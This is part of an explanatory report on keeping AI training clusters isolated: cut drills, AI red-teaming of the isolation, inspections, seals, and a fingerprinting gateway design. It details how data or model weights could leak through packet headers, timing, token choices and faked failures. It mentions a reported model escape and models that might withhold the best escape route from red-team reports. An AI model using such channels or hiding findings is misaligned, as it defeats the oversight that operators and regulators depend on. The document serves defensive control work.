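A clean measurement shows that nothing unexpected crossed the link while it was being recorded, but the link may still allow such traffic. An hour's recording has only about a 4% chance of catching a program that sends one message a day, so staff should leave the taps running for as long as the site is isolated.

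### Practicing the cut

A drill tests the people and the procedure as well as the equipment. Timing should start when the responsible person gives the order, not when a technician reaches the router, because much of the delay may come from checking the order and finding someone who can log in.

This is an illustrative record for an imaginary cluster with eight external links:

| Measure | Target | Result |
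|---|---|---|
| Time from order to first link cut | 3 minutes | 2 minutes 40 seconds |
| Time from order to last link cut | 10 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Links cut at first attempt | 8 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| Test packets that got out after staff reported the site isolated | 0 of 1,000 | 14 of 1,000 |
| Positive controls that raised an alarm | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Management functions still working | 12 of 12 | 11 of 12 |
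| Time from approval to restored service | 4 hours | 5 hours 30 minutes |

After nine minutes, staff reported that the site was isolated. But the central configuration system had reopened the eighth port, and they noticed only when test packets arrived outside the site. If that link ran at 10 Gbit/s, about 1.3 TB could have left during the 17 minutes when everyone believed the site was closed.

The time taken to cut the last link matters much more than the average time per link, because one open link is enough to keep the cluster connected. A high success rate for each link can also mean a much lower rate for all of them together. If staff cut each link at the first attempt 95% of the time, and failures are independent, they cut all eight at the first attempt only 66% of the time.

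The management functions on the list should be real tasks, such as opening a server's console, restarting a test machine, reading temperatures and collecting a log. In the example, staff couldn't reach the consoles in one row of racks. That failure is easy to fix after a drill but could be very damaging during an incident.

There is little public data on how fast AI companies can cut off a cluster. The nearest figure is for stopping models. According to the Chinese technology site IT Home, OpenAI has built a "Control Room" that can stop further model output from research jobs within 35 seconds of an order. The control is part of the infrastructure that runs the models, so research teams don't each have to build their own. Stopping the models doesn't replace cutting the links, because a program that a model has already started might keep running. At 100 Gbit/s, such a program could send out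 more than 400 GB in 35 seconds.

Drills are better at finding faults than at proving reliability. If a procedure failed 26% of the time, ten drills would still all succeed about 5% of the time. To rule out a 5% failure rate with the same confidence, an operator would need 59 successful drills. Few companies will interrupt a large cluster that often, so most drills can cover one link or one shift, with a full cut perhaps once or twice a year. Some drills should happen at night, when fewer people are available.

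### Letting AI agents attack the isolation

A traditional penetration test gives a few experts a few weeks to look for weaknesses. This was reasonably realistic when most attackers also had limited time. A company can now run many capable AI agents at once, and any of them might look for a way out while doing its ordinary work. OpenAI's red-team agents found flaws in almost every service that OpenAI had kept connected. An isolation test therefore has to allow for an attacker that is already inside, works quickly and keeps trying.

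OpenAI says that groups of its best models continuously attack its own defenses, looking for ways to reach the internet, get past other barriers and contact agents that should be out of their reach. In guidelines published on 29 September, it recommends repeatedly testing the sandboxes, the research infrastructure and the perimeter, using checkpoints (saved versions of models still in training). The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* reports that the guidelines also cover every service a model could touch during training, including stored copies of the web.

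The test should use the current model, because last year's may miss weaknesses that this year's can find. This is risky, since the operator is asking a dangerous system to do what the isolation is meant to prevent. The guidelines require a safety analysis first. Running the test on a separate copy of the network is safer, but the copy may not have the real network's mistakes. The Straits Times attributes the September escape to a configuration error, which is easy to lose when someone builds a clean copy. Staff should therefore compare the copy's settings with the real ones before trusting the result.

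The standard in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) is that no single compromise opens a way to the internet. Staff can check a network against it by giving a red team control of each service in turn and seeing whether the team can reach the internet. With 12 services, that takes 12 tests, and testing every pair would take another 66.

The test results can decide whether training goes ahead. Anthropic uses the UK AI Safety Institute's definition of a safety case, which is "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence" that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. For an isolated cluster, the argument might be that the model can't reach the internet without setting off an alarm, and that staff can cut the links before the model does serious damage. The red-team results support the first claim and the drills support the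 second. If either test fails, the argument fails, and the operator has to fix the problem and repeat the test before continuing the training.

In a statement of 23 October, reproduced by ETV Bharat, OpenAI said that red-teaming with large amounts of computing power is now part of the safety cases it uses to decide whether frontier training can proceed. But in its September guidelines, OpenAI called safety cases an aspiration and acknowledged that it is hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

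Staff can estimate how many flaws the red team has missed by planting harmless ones in the copy. Suppose they plant ten, and the agents find eight of them along with 12 real ones. If real flaws are as easy to find as planted ones, there were about 15 real flaws (12 / 0.8), so about three remain. The true number is probably higher, because real flaws that nobody has noticed are likely to be harder to find than the ones staff thought of.

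Planted flaws can also help staff detect a model that withholds findings. A model that has learned to hide its aims might report minor weaknesses but not the best route out. Staff should be suspicious if it reports far fewer planted flaws than other models of similar ability. It might still report every flaw it recognizes as planted and conceal a real one, so a red team should include models from more than one company, as well as human experts.

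### When to test again

A test result applies to the network as it was on that day. These changes should trigger a new test:

| Change | What to test again |
|---|---|
| New or replaced equipment | Configurations, test traffic from its segment, a physical check for extra links |
| Changed firewall rule, route or allow-list entry | What can leave before and after the change |
| Vendor visit | Seals, active ports, light levels and test traffic from any equipment the vendor touched |
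| Firmware update or restart | Saved settings, test traffic and positive controls |
| More capable AI model on the cluster | The red-team attack |
| New staff or changed building systems | A drill |
| Fix for a known flaw | The test that found it, run by someone who didn't make the fix |

Software can automate much of this testing. *Network Analysis with Parametric NetKAT* (2026) describes a Batfish query that compares two versions of a network and shows differences in where a packet can go. An operator can run it on every proposed rule change and reject any that opens a new path out of the cluster. *Real time Network Policy Checking Using Header Space Analysis* describes how a network can change rapidly with customers' demands, traffic and settings, and proposes checking each change from a central controller.

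People have to report physical changes, and sometimes they forget. A technician who moves a cable to reach a broken fan may not think of it as a network change. The site should therefore run the short 1,000-connection test every week, even if nobody has reported a change.

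## Showing an outside party that the cluster is isolated

An operator whose cluster has passed its tests has good reason to trust the isolation, but a regulator or a rival state doesn't, because the operator owns the test equipment, drew the plans and keeps the logs. It could unplug an extra link on the day of the test, leave a cable duct off the plans, or add false entries to the logs.

An outsider therefore needs evidence that the operator can't easily fake, from inspections, seals, cameras and devices on the links that stay open.

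### Proving that a link does not exist

To claim that a cluster is isolated is to claim that something is absent. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report by Harack, Trager and colleagues on how states could check each other's compliance with AI agreements, points out that it is much harder to prove that something doesn't exist than that it does. A state can prove that it has an AI capability by demonstrating it, but proving that it lacks one may take a lot of varied evidence. Proving absence gets harder as electronics get smaller, and the report mentions small drones as a way to get a transmitter into a building.

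Inspectors deal with this problem in three ways. They start from a declaration, which gives them specific claims to check. They look for things the declaration leaves out. And where they know the total of something, they account for all of it, so that little can be hidden.

This last approach works well for fiber. Suppose 144 strands enter a building and the operator declares eight links of two strands each. The other 128 strands should end at a panel near the wall with nothing attached. An inspector can count them in an afternoon and seal the panel. Radio links have no known total to check against, so accounting for every strand of fiber doesn't rule out a radio modem.

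The amount of evidence needed depends on who is asking. A domestic regulator can prosecute an operator for a false inventory and demand records from its carriers, while a rival state can do neither. Baker and colleagues plan for a government directing chip designers, manufacturers, cloud companies and users to deceive the inspectors together, which rules out most of the usual ways of gaining assurance by trusting one of those parties.

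### Inspections, seals and cameras

Baker and colleagues propose six main layers: security features in chips, network taps, analog sensors (such as power meters), whistleblower programs, interviews and national intelligence work. They list design checks, inspections and cameras only as supplements, because each covers too little or a determined state could get around it. But they want to verify what thousands of chips have computed, which nobody can see by looking at a rack. Checking isolation mostly means finding cables and radios, so physical checks deserve a bigger role here.

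| Evidence | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Design check | The building has no hidden rooms or ducts | Someone can add a duct later |
| Inspection | Which equipment and cables are there | It is accurate only for that day |
| Seals | Whether anyone has opened a port, panel or cabinet | Someone has to come back and look |
| Cameras | Who approached the cable entrances and racks | They can't see inside a case |
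| Taps at the boundary | What crosses the declared links | They miss every other link |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | What the staff know | Very few people may know about a hidden link |

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sends inspectors to nuclear sites during construction to look for hidden rooms and piping. Inspectors could check a data center's design in the same way, by photographing the cable ducts before the builders close the walls.

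Full inspections take a lot of work. Harack and colleagues expect inspectors to be busiest at the start, when they check that all the hardware matches the declaration. They would return when the operator replaces equipment, when they want to investigate a suspicion (a "challenge inspection"), and at random. The rules for inspections can also take years to negotiate. The inspection protocol of the 1991 START treaty on nuclear weapons is 500 pages long.

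Seals and cameras are used to detect tampering between inspectors' visits. A numbered plastic seal is easy to copy, so a rival state would want one that is harder to copy. Harack and colleagues mention adhesive glitter and photographs as a cheap way to identify individual chips, and the same method works for seals. The inspector spreads glitter glue over the edge of a panel and photographs the random pattern, which is very hard to reproduce once broken. Baker and colleagues suggest tamper-evident cases for monitoring devices, with inspectors routinely examining a random sample.

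The cameras should be tamper-evident too, and inspectors should check them on site, as the IAEA does. A live video feed to the inspector's office would add a fast external link. The recordings should therefore stay in a locked recorder at the site, and the cameras should point at doors and cable panels, away from screens.

Staff can tell inspectors about things the cameras miss. Baker and colleagues propose letting employees confidentially read some of their employer's claims and meet inspectors regularly in person. For an isolated cluster, the technicians could read the link inventory and say whether it is complete. This works best when a deception needs many accomplices, as it might if it concerned a large AI model that hundreds of people contribute to. It works less well against a secretly installed modem, because one technician can install it alone.

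### Four kinds of digital perimeter

Physical checks show which links exist, but not what crosses the ones that stay open. Harack and colleagues use the term "digital perimeter" for a boundary that data can't cross without the inspector noticing. They describe four kinds:

- An air gap, where encrypted files arrive and leave physically and the keys travel separately.
- Network verification, where devices record a fingerprint of all the traffic at the site's boundary, and possibly also around each group of racks.
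- A cryptographic boundary, where hardware encrypts everything that leaves with one key from the operator and another from the inspector, so neither can read it alone.
- Network verification and a cryptographic boundary together.

All four depend on the physical checks to confirm that the hardware inside has no other way to communicate and that nobody can bring in more hardware.

Harack and colleagues say it is unclear how anyone could reliably verify an air-gapped facility. Blocking wired connections is relatively easy, but ruling out every radio signal, sound or person that could carry data out is much harder. The inspector also gets no readings between visits.

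The cryptographic boundary suits a cluster that is training a model, because the finished model leaves encrypted and nobody can use it until the inspector approves it and releases a key. If a cluster runs a service whose customers have to read the answers immediately, the inspector has to rely on network verification instead.

Taps at the boundary are also more practical than taps inside the cluster. Baker and colleagues place theirs between chips, servers or racks, where the data from one tap could fill a 1 TB drive in 0.1 to 10 seconds, so the taps would have to record random samples or analyze the data as it passes. Far less data crosses the site's boundary, so a device there can process all of it.

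### How the Secure Gateway Device works

The most detailed design for such a device is the Secure Gateway Device, a fingerprinting gateway by Cankaya and colleagues. It prevents the inspector from seeing the contents of the traffic and removes places where the operator could hide a message.

The device sits just inside the gateway that decrypts customers' requests from the internet. Each request passes through the device on its way to the GPUs, and the answer takes the same path back. If the site also encrypts its internal traffic, the device fingerprints the encrypted version, and the operator has to keep the keys needed to decrypt it for a later check. A very large site would probably need many smaller devices, perhaps one for each group of several thousand processors.

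**Cleaning the headers.** The sender can choose some values in a packet's header. A customer can send one hidden bit per request by choosing between ports 5000 and 5001. At 1,000 requests a second, that adds up to about 10 MB a day. When the cluster opens a connection, its choice of port can carry nearly 15 bits.

The device overwrites these values and keeps a table of the originals so that replies still reach the right program. It can set padding to zero, but some values must be unpredictable, because an outsider who guessed them might hijack the connection. If either side chose the random values, it could hide its own messages in them.

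The operator and the inspector therefore choose the random values together. Suppose the operator's machine picks 1011 and the inspector's picks 0110. Each machine first commits to its number, for example by sending a hash of it, and reveals it only after receiving the other's commitment. The device combines the two numbers by writing 1 wherever they differ and 0 elsewhere, which gives 1101. The result is random as long as at least one side chose randomly. Real values are much longer, and the machines prepare them in advance so that packets don't have to wait.

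**Re-timing the packets.** The gaps between packets can also carry a message, so the device collects packets and releases them on a fixed schedule. The number of packets in each batch can still carry information. A 100 Gbit/s link can carry about 625,000 packets of 200 bytes in 10 milliseconds, so choosing the number could convey up to 19 bits per batch. The order in which packets from different connections leave could convey far more. Cankaya and colleagues propose fixing both the number of packets per connection and the order of the connections. The operator could then signal only by opening and closing connections.

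A processor calculates a hash of the contents of each group of packets and sends it to the inspector over a separate fiber. Small groups produce a huge number of hashes to store, but if the groups are very large, checking one hash might mean repeating a month of the cluster's work.

Neither side has to trust the other's processors, because passive optical splitters, like those in ordinary network taps, give each side a copy of what the other's equipment sends. The operator uses a splitter to check that only correct hashes go to the inspector. An optical isolator, which lets light through in only one direction, stops the operator from interfering with the inspector's copy.

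The hash processor could still signal to the inspector by varying when it sends hashes, so the hashes pass through a re-timing device that the operator controls. The inspector has a splitter after that device to check that the operator hasn't changed any hashes. Both sides can also watch the cleaned traffic and confirm that its headers contain the random values they agreed on.

### Checking a sample of the records

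A hash alone can't establish whether the traffic was legitimate, so the inspector picks some hashes at random and the operator has to produce the original prompts and answers. A separate, secure data center reruns the prompts through the declared model and checks that the answers match the hashes. The inspector learns the result without reading the text.

If a fraction p of the records is false and the inspector checks k of them at random, the probability of finding at least one false record is

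1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If 0.1% of the records are false, an inspector who samples 3,200 of them has a 96% chance of finding at least one false record (1 − 0.999³²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.96). The sample size needed doesn't depend on how much traffic the cluster handles, so a large site doesn't need a larger sample. But if only 0.01% of the records are false, the chance falls to 27%.

Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a cluster of 100,000 GPUs could send out up to 40 GB a second, or about 3,460 TB a day, in the wasteful format that chatbots use. A thief who disguised 1 TB of model weights as ordinary answers would need only about 0.03% of one day's traffic. If all records are the same size, checking 3,200 of that day's records at random gives a 60% chance of finding the theft. If the thief spreads it over 30 days and the inspector makes only 3,200 checks in the whole month, the chance falls to about 3%. The inspector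 should therefore base the number of checks on the smallest theft that would matter, and repeat them every day.

The formula is even less useful for links and seals. One open port is enough to defeat isolation, and an inspector who checks 200 of 2,000 seals has only a 10% chance of finding a single broken one. Checking every seal on an external link is practical at most sites.

The operator must store all the traffic the inspector might ask for. In the wasteful format, a year's output from the 100,000 GPUs would take up about 1,260 petabytes. The hard drives would cost around €22.5 million, which Cankaya and colleagues put at less than 1% of the cost of such a data center. Better formats and compression could greatly reduce the storage needed.

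### What could still get out

The biggest remaining channel is the text that the model produces. A model usually picks each token partly at random, so an operator could hide a message in the choices. A checker can detect most hidden messages by repeating the computation with the same random numbers. However, rounding differs slightly between runs, so the checker has to accept small differences in the answers, which leaves the operator some room to hide information.

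Cankaya and colleagues estimate that this freedom could hide 0.1 bits per token. For 200,000 GPUs producing 2,000 tokens a second each, the total is

200,000 × 2,000 × 0.1 = 40,000,000 bits per second

At 40 Mbit/s, 1 TB would leave in about 2.3 days. This is a worst case, in which every GPU is fully busy and the operator controls all the outputs. Without the repeat computation, each token could carry up to 17 bits, and 1 TB could leave in about 20 minutes.

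The best remedy is to make the model's calculations exactly repeatable, so that the checker can reject any difference. This is already possible when the hardware, software and batch size stay the same, and the Chinese company DeepSeek has published software meant to do it with little loss of speed. The operator would have to record how it grouped the requests and which software versions it used. The device could also add a little noise to the model's choices to obscure any hidden message, though this needs an extra exchange with the GPUs for every token.

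Faked failures are a much smaller channel for leaking data. An operator could stop an answer at a chosen token and blame the hardware. At the failure rate Meta reported when training its Llama 3 model, 200,000 GPUs would have about 96 failures a day. If answers can be 8,000 tokens long, each stopping point can convey up to 13 bits, or about 1 kbit a day in total. That is too little to steal a model but enough to leak a few encryption keys. Inspectors can look for unusual failure rates, and the device could fake some failures itself to scramble the message.

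Nobody has yet validated the complete design in practice. Other researchers have built devices that clean headers at 100 Gbit/s, and stock exchanges use similar equipment to record trades. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months, and they want security specialists to attack it. Their estimates are a reasonable guide to which channels matter most, but don't show that a finished device would perform this well.

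The design also assumes that no other link exists. A hidden modem would bypass the device, and so might signals sent through radio emissions, power lines or heat. The device also doesn't limit hidden messages coming in, because customers can write anything in a prompt. An outsider could use prompts to send instructions to a program in the cluster, even if the program could barely answer.

### When the site serves no customers

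Full isolation removes the hardest part of this problem. The cluster receives no customer prompts that could hide instructions and sends no answers that could hide weights, so the 40 Mbit/s channel disappears. The inspector no longer needs a second data center to repeat the model's work.

For each link that staff have unplugged, the inspector seals both ends of the fiber or takes away the cable, and checks that no light reaches the port. Any light on that port is a violation, whatever data it carries.

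If the site sends out only the fixed-format summaries of 6.6 kB a day, they total 2.4 MB a year, and the inspector can read every message. A management link is harder to check because administrators type freely, but a low speed cap and the jump host's recordings limit what someone could hide in it. Cankaya and colleagues' software simulation handled about 39 Mbit/s, far too slow for a busy AI service but ample for a capped management link. A management link might therefore be the best place to try out the device.

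Inspectors still can't tell what the GPUs are computing. Cankaya and colleagues worry most about a hidden computation with a result short enough to fit in a very short message, such as which of several designs works. If the agreement restricts the computation itself, inspectors have to examine the storage before anyone restores the links, or use the sensors and chip-level checks that Baker and colleagues propose.

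### What a licence could require

Proposals for outside control of AI data centers go well beyond isolation. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues drafted a treaty under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to halt the most advanced AI development. It would require any group of chips more powerful than 16 NVIDIA H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, to be kept in monitored facilities. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the chips. They acknowledge that the political will for such a treaty doesn't exist yet.

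The AI Kill Switch Act, a US federal bill, had not become law when ITPro wrote about it. A data center's existing obligations depend on its country, permits and contracts, so its operator needs legal advice.

The following draft illustrates what a licence could say. It does not come from any existing law or licence, and its figures are only starting points.

| Subject | Illustrative condition |
|---|---|
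| Link inventory | The operator declares every external link, including inactive ones, and reports changes within 24 hours. |
| Time to isolate | Within 10 minutes of an order, staff block all production traffic on every link. Within an hour, they unplug the fiber. |
| Retained functions | For 90 days after the cut, staff on site can restart servers, open consoles, control the cooling and save all logs. |
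| Drills | The operator cuts one link a month and the whole site once a year. The regulator picks the date of the full drill. |
| Inspection | Inspectors may enter at two hours' notice, trace any cable and check any seal. They may not connect a device to the cluster without the operator's consent. |
| Order to cut | The operator's shift leader or the regulator's duty officer may order a cut. The regulator's order expires after 72 hours unless a court extends it. |
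| Reconnection | After a cut that the regulator ordered, the operator's accountable executive and the regulator must both approve reconnection. If the order expires, the operator may reconnect alone. |
| Penalties | The operator pays a fine for each undeclared link and a much larger one for concealing a link. Refusing an inspection suspends the licence. |

The time limit applies to the last link that staff close. Since someone could copy the weights out over a fast uplink in well under 10 minutes, a licence might also cap the cluster's normal egress.

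Two hours' notice is enough time to unplug a modem and hide it. The notice period therefore only works if seals and cameras can show what happened while the inspectors were on their way. Without them, inspectors would need the right to enter immediately.

The draft sets no penalty for failing a drill. If it did, operators would practice only the easy cases or report success too early. It makes more sense to fine an operator that hides a failure or doesn't fix it.

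One person can order the cluster disconnected, just as one administrator can close a link. Keeping it offline for longer is a bigger decision, so it needs a court's approval. The court must be able to sit within 72 hours and hear secret evidence, or the time limit could force a dangerous reconnection.

Rival states would not accept a foreign official with the power to shut down a national AI cluster. Scher and colleagues would put their treaty under an Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China. Such a council could request a cut, and the host country's own staff would carry it out. If they refused, the other side could treat the refusal as evidence of a violation. Baker and colleagues say nuclear agreements handle a lack of cooperation this way.

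### Objections to outside control

Operators will object that a duty to isolate causes outages. A false alarm or a badly run drill could take down a service that hospitals or banks depend on. The Facebook and Rogers outages show how long recovery can take when engineers lose management access. A gateway device adds another risk, because if it fails, it has to block traffic to keep the perimeter intact.

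A full drill once a year is a modest burden for a training cluster. A six-hour drill takes up less than 0.1% of the cluster's year, and jobs have to be saved and resumed. A cluster that serves customers needs a second site that can take over, and a licence could require one before the first drill. A small company with only one site could still object, and might reasonably ask for longer limits or help with the cost.

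A government could also misuse the power to cut a cluster off, for example to punish a company that criticized it or to help a competitor. Scher and colleagues admit that their treaty would create some opportunities for authoritarian abuse. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. Waiting for approval would delay an emergency cut, so the draft applies the safeguard afterward, through the 72-hour limit.

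Under the draft, the operator's staff disconnect the cluster by unplugging the cables when the regulator phones the site. A remote switch in the regulator's office would be faster, but it would need a permanent link into each site, and anyone who broke into the office could use it to shut down every licensed cluster at once. Staff can refuse an obviously abusive order and go to court, although a government willing to send police can overcome that.

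When states refuse inspections, they often do so to protect secrets. Harack and colleagues give the example of Saddam Hussein, who obstructed UN weapons inspectors partly because he feared they would reveal how his regime protected itself. Harack and colleagues are more optimistic about data centers, where an inspector walking through sees mainly the layout, equipment and cables that the inspection is meant to check. The host can send an escort with the inspector, as in nuclear inspections, and should keep AI clusters away from secret military equipment.

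The records need more care than the visit. A complete link inventory would be very useful to an attacker, so inspectors should read it on site or keep it offline. Hashes of short text can also reveal that text. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that an inspector with one specialized chip could work out a phrase of fewer than seven tokens within a month by hashing every plausible guess. Hashing at least ten tokens together prevents this.

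The inspector's equipment may also give attackers a new way in, because a tap or camera could contain a hidden radio or a flaw that lets an intruder into the cluster. Baker and colleagues recommend using simple, open designs that both sides have examined, and having the host take apart a random sample of the devices. They would often keep the devices off the internet too, so that nobody could send a sabotage command to many of them at once. Harack and colleagues accept that checking compliance creates new paths for attack, but they think the extra scrutiny might leave a site more secure overall. They also suggest paying outsiders to find flaws in published designs.

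That hope is plausible for a passive splitter, which has no software to attack. It is less plausible for an inspector's login to the site's evidence server, because that login is an inbound connection with all the usual weaknesses. For an isolated cluster, inspectors should collect the records in person instead of logging in.
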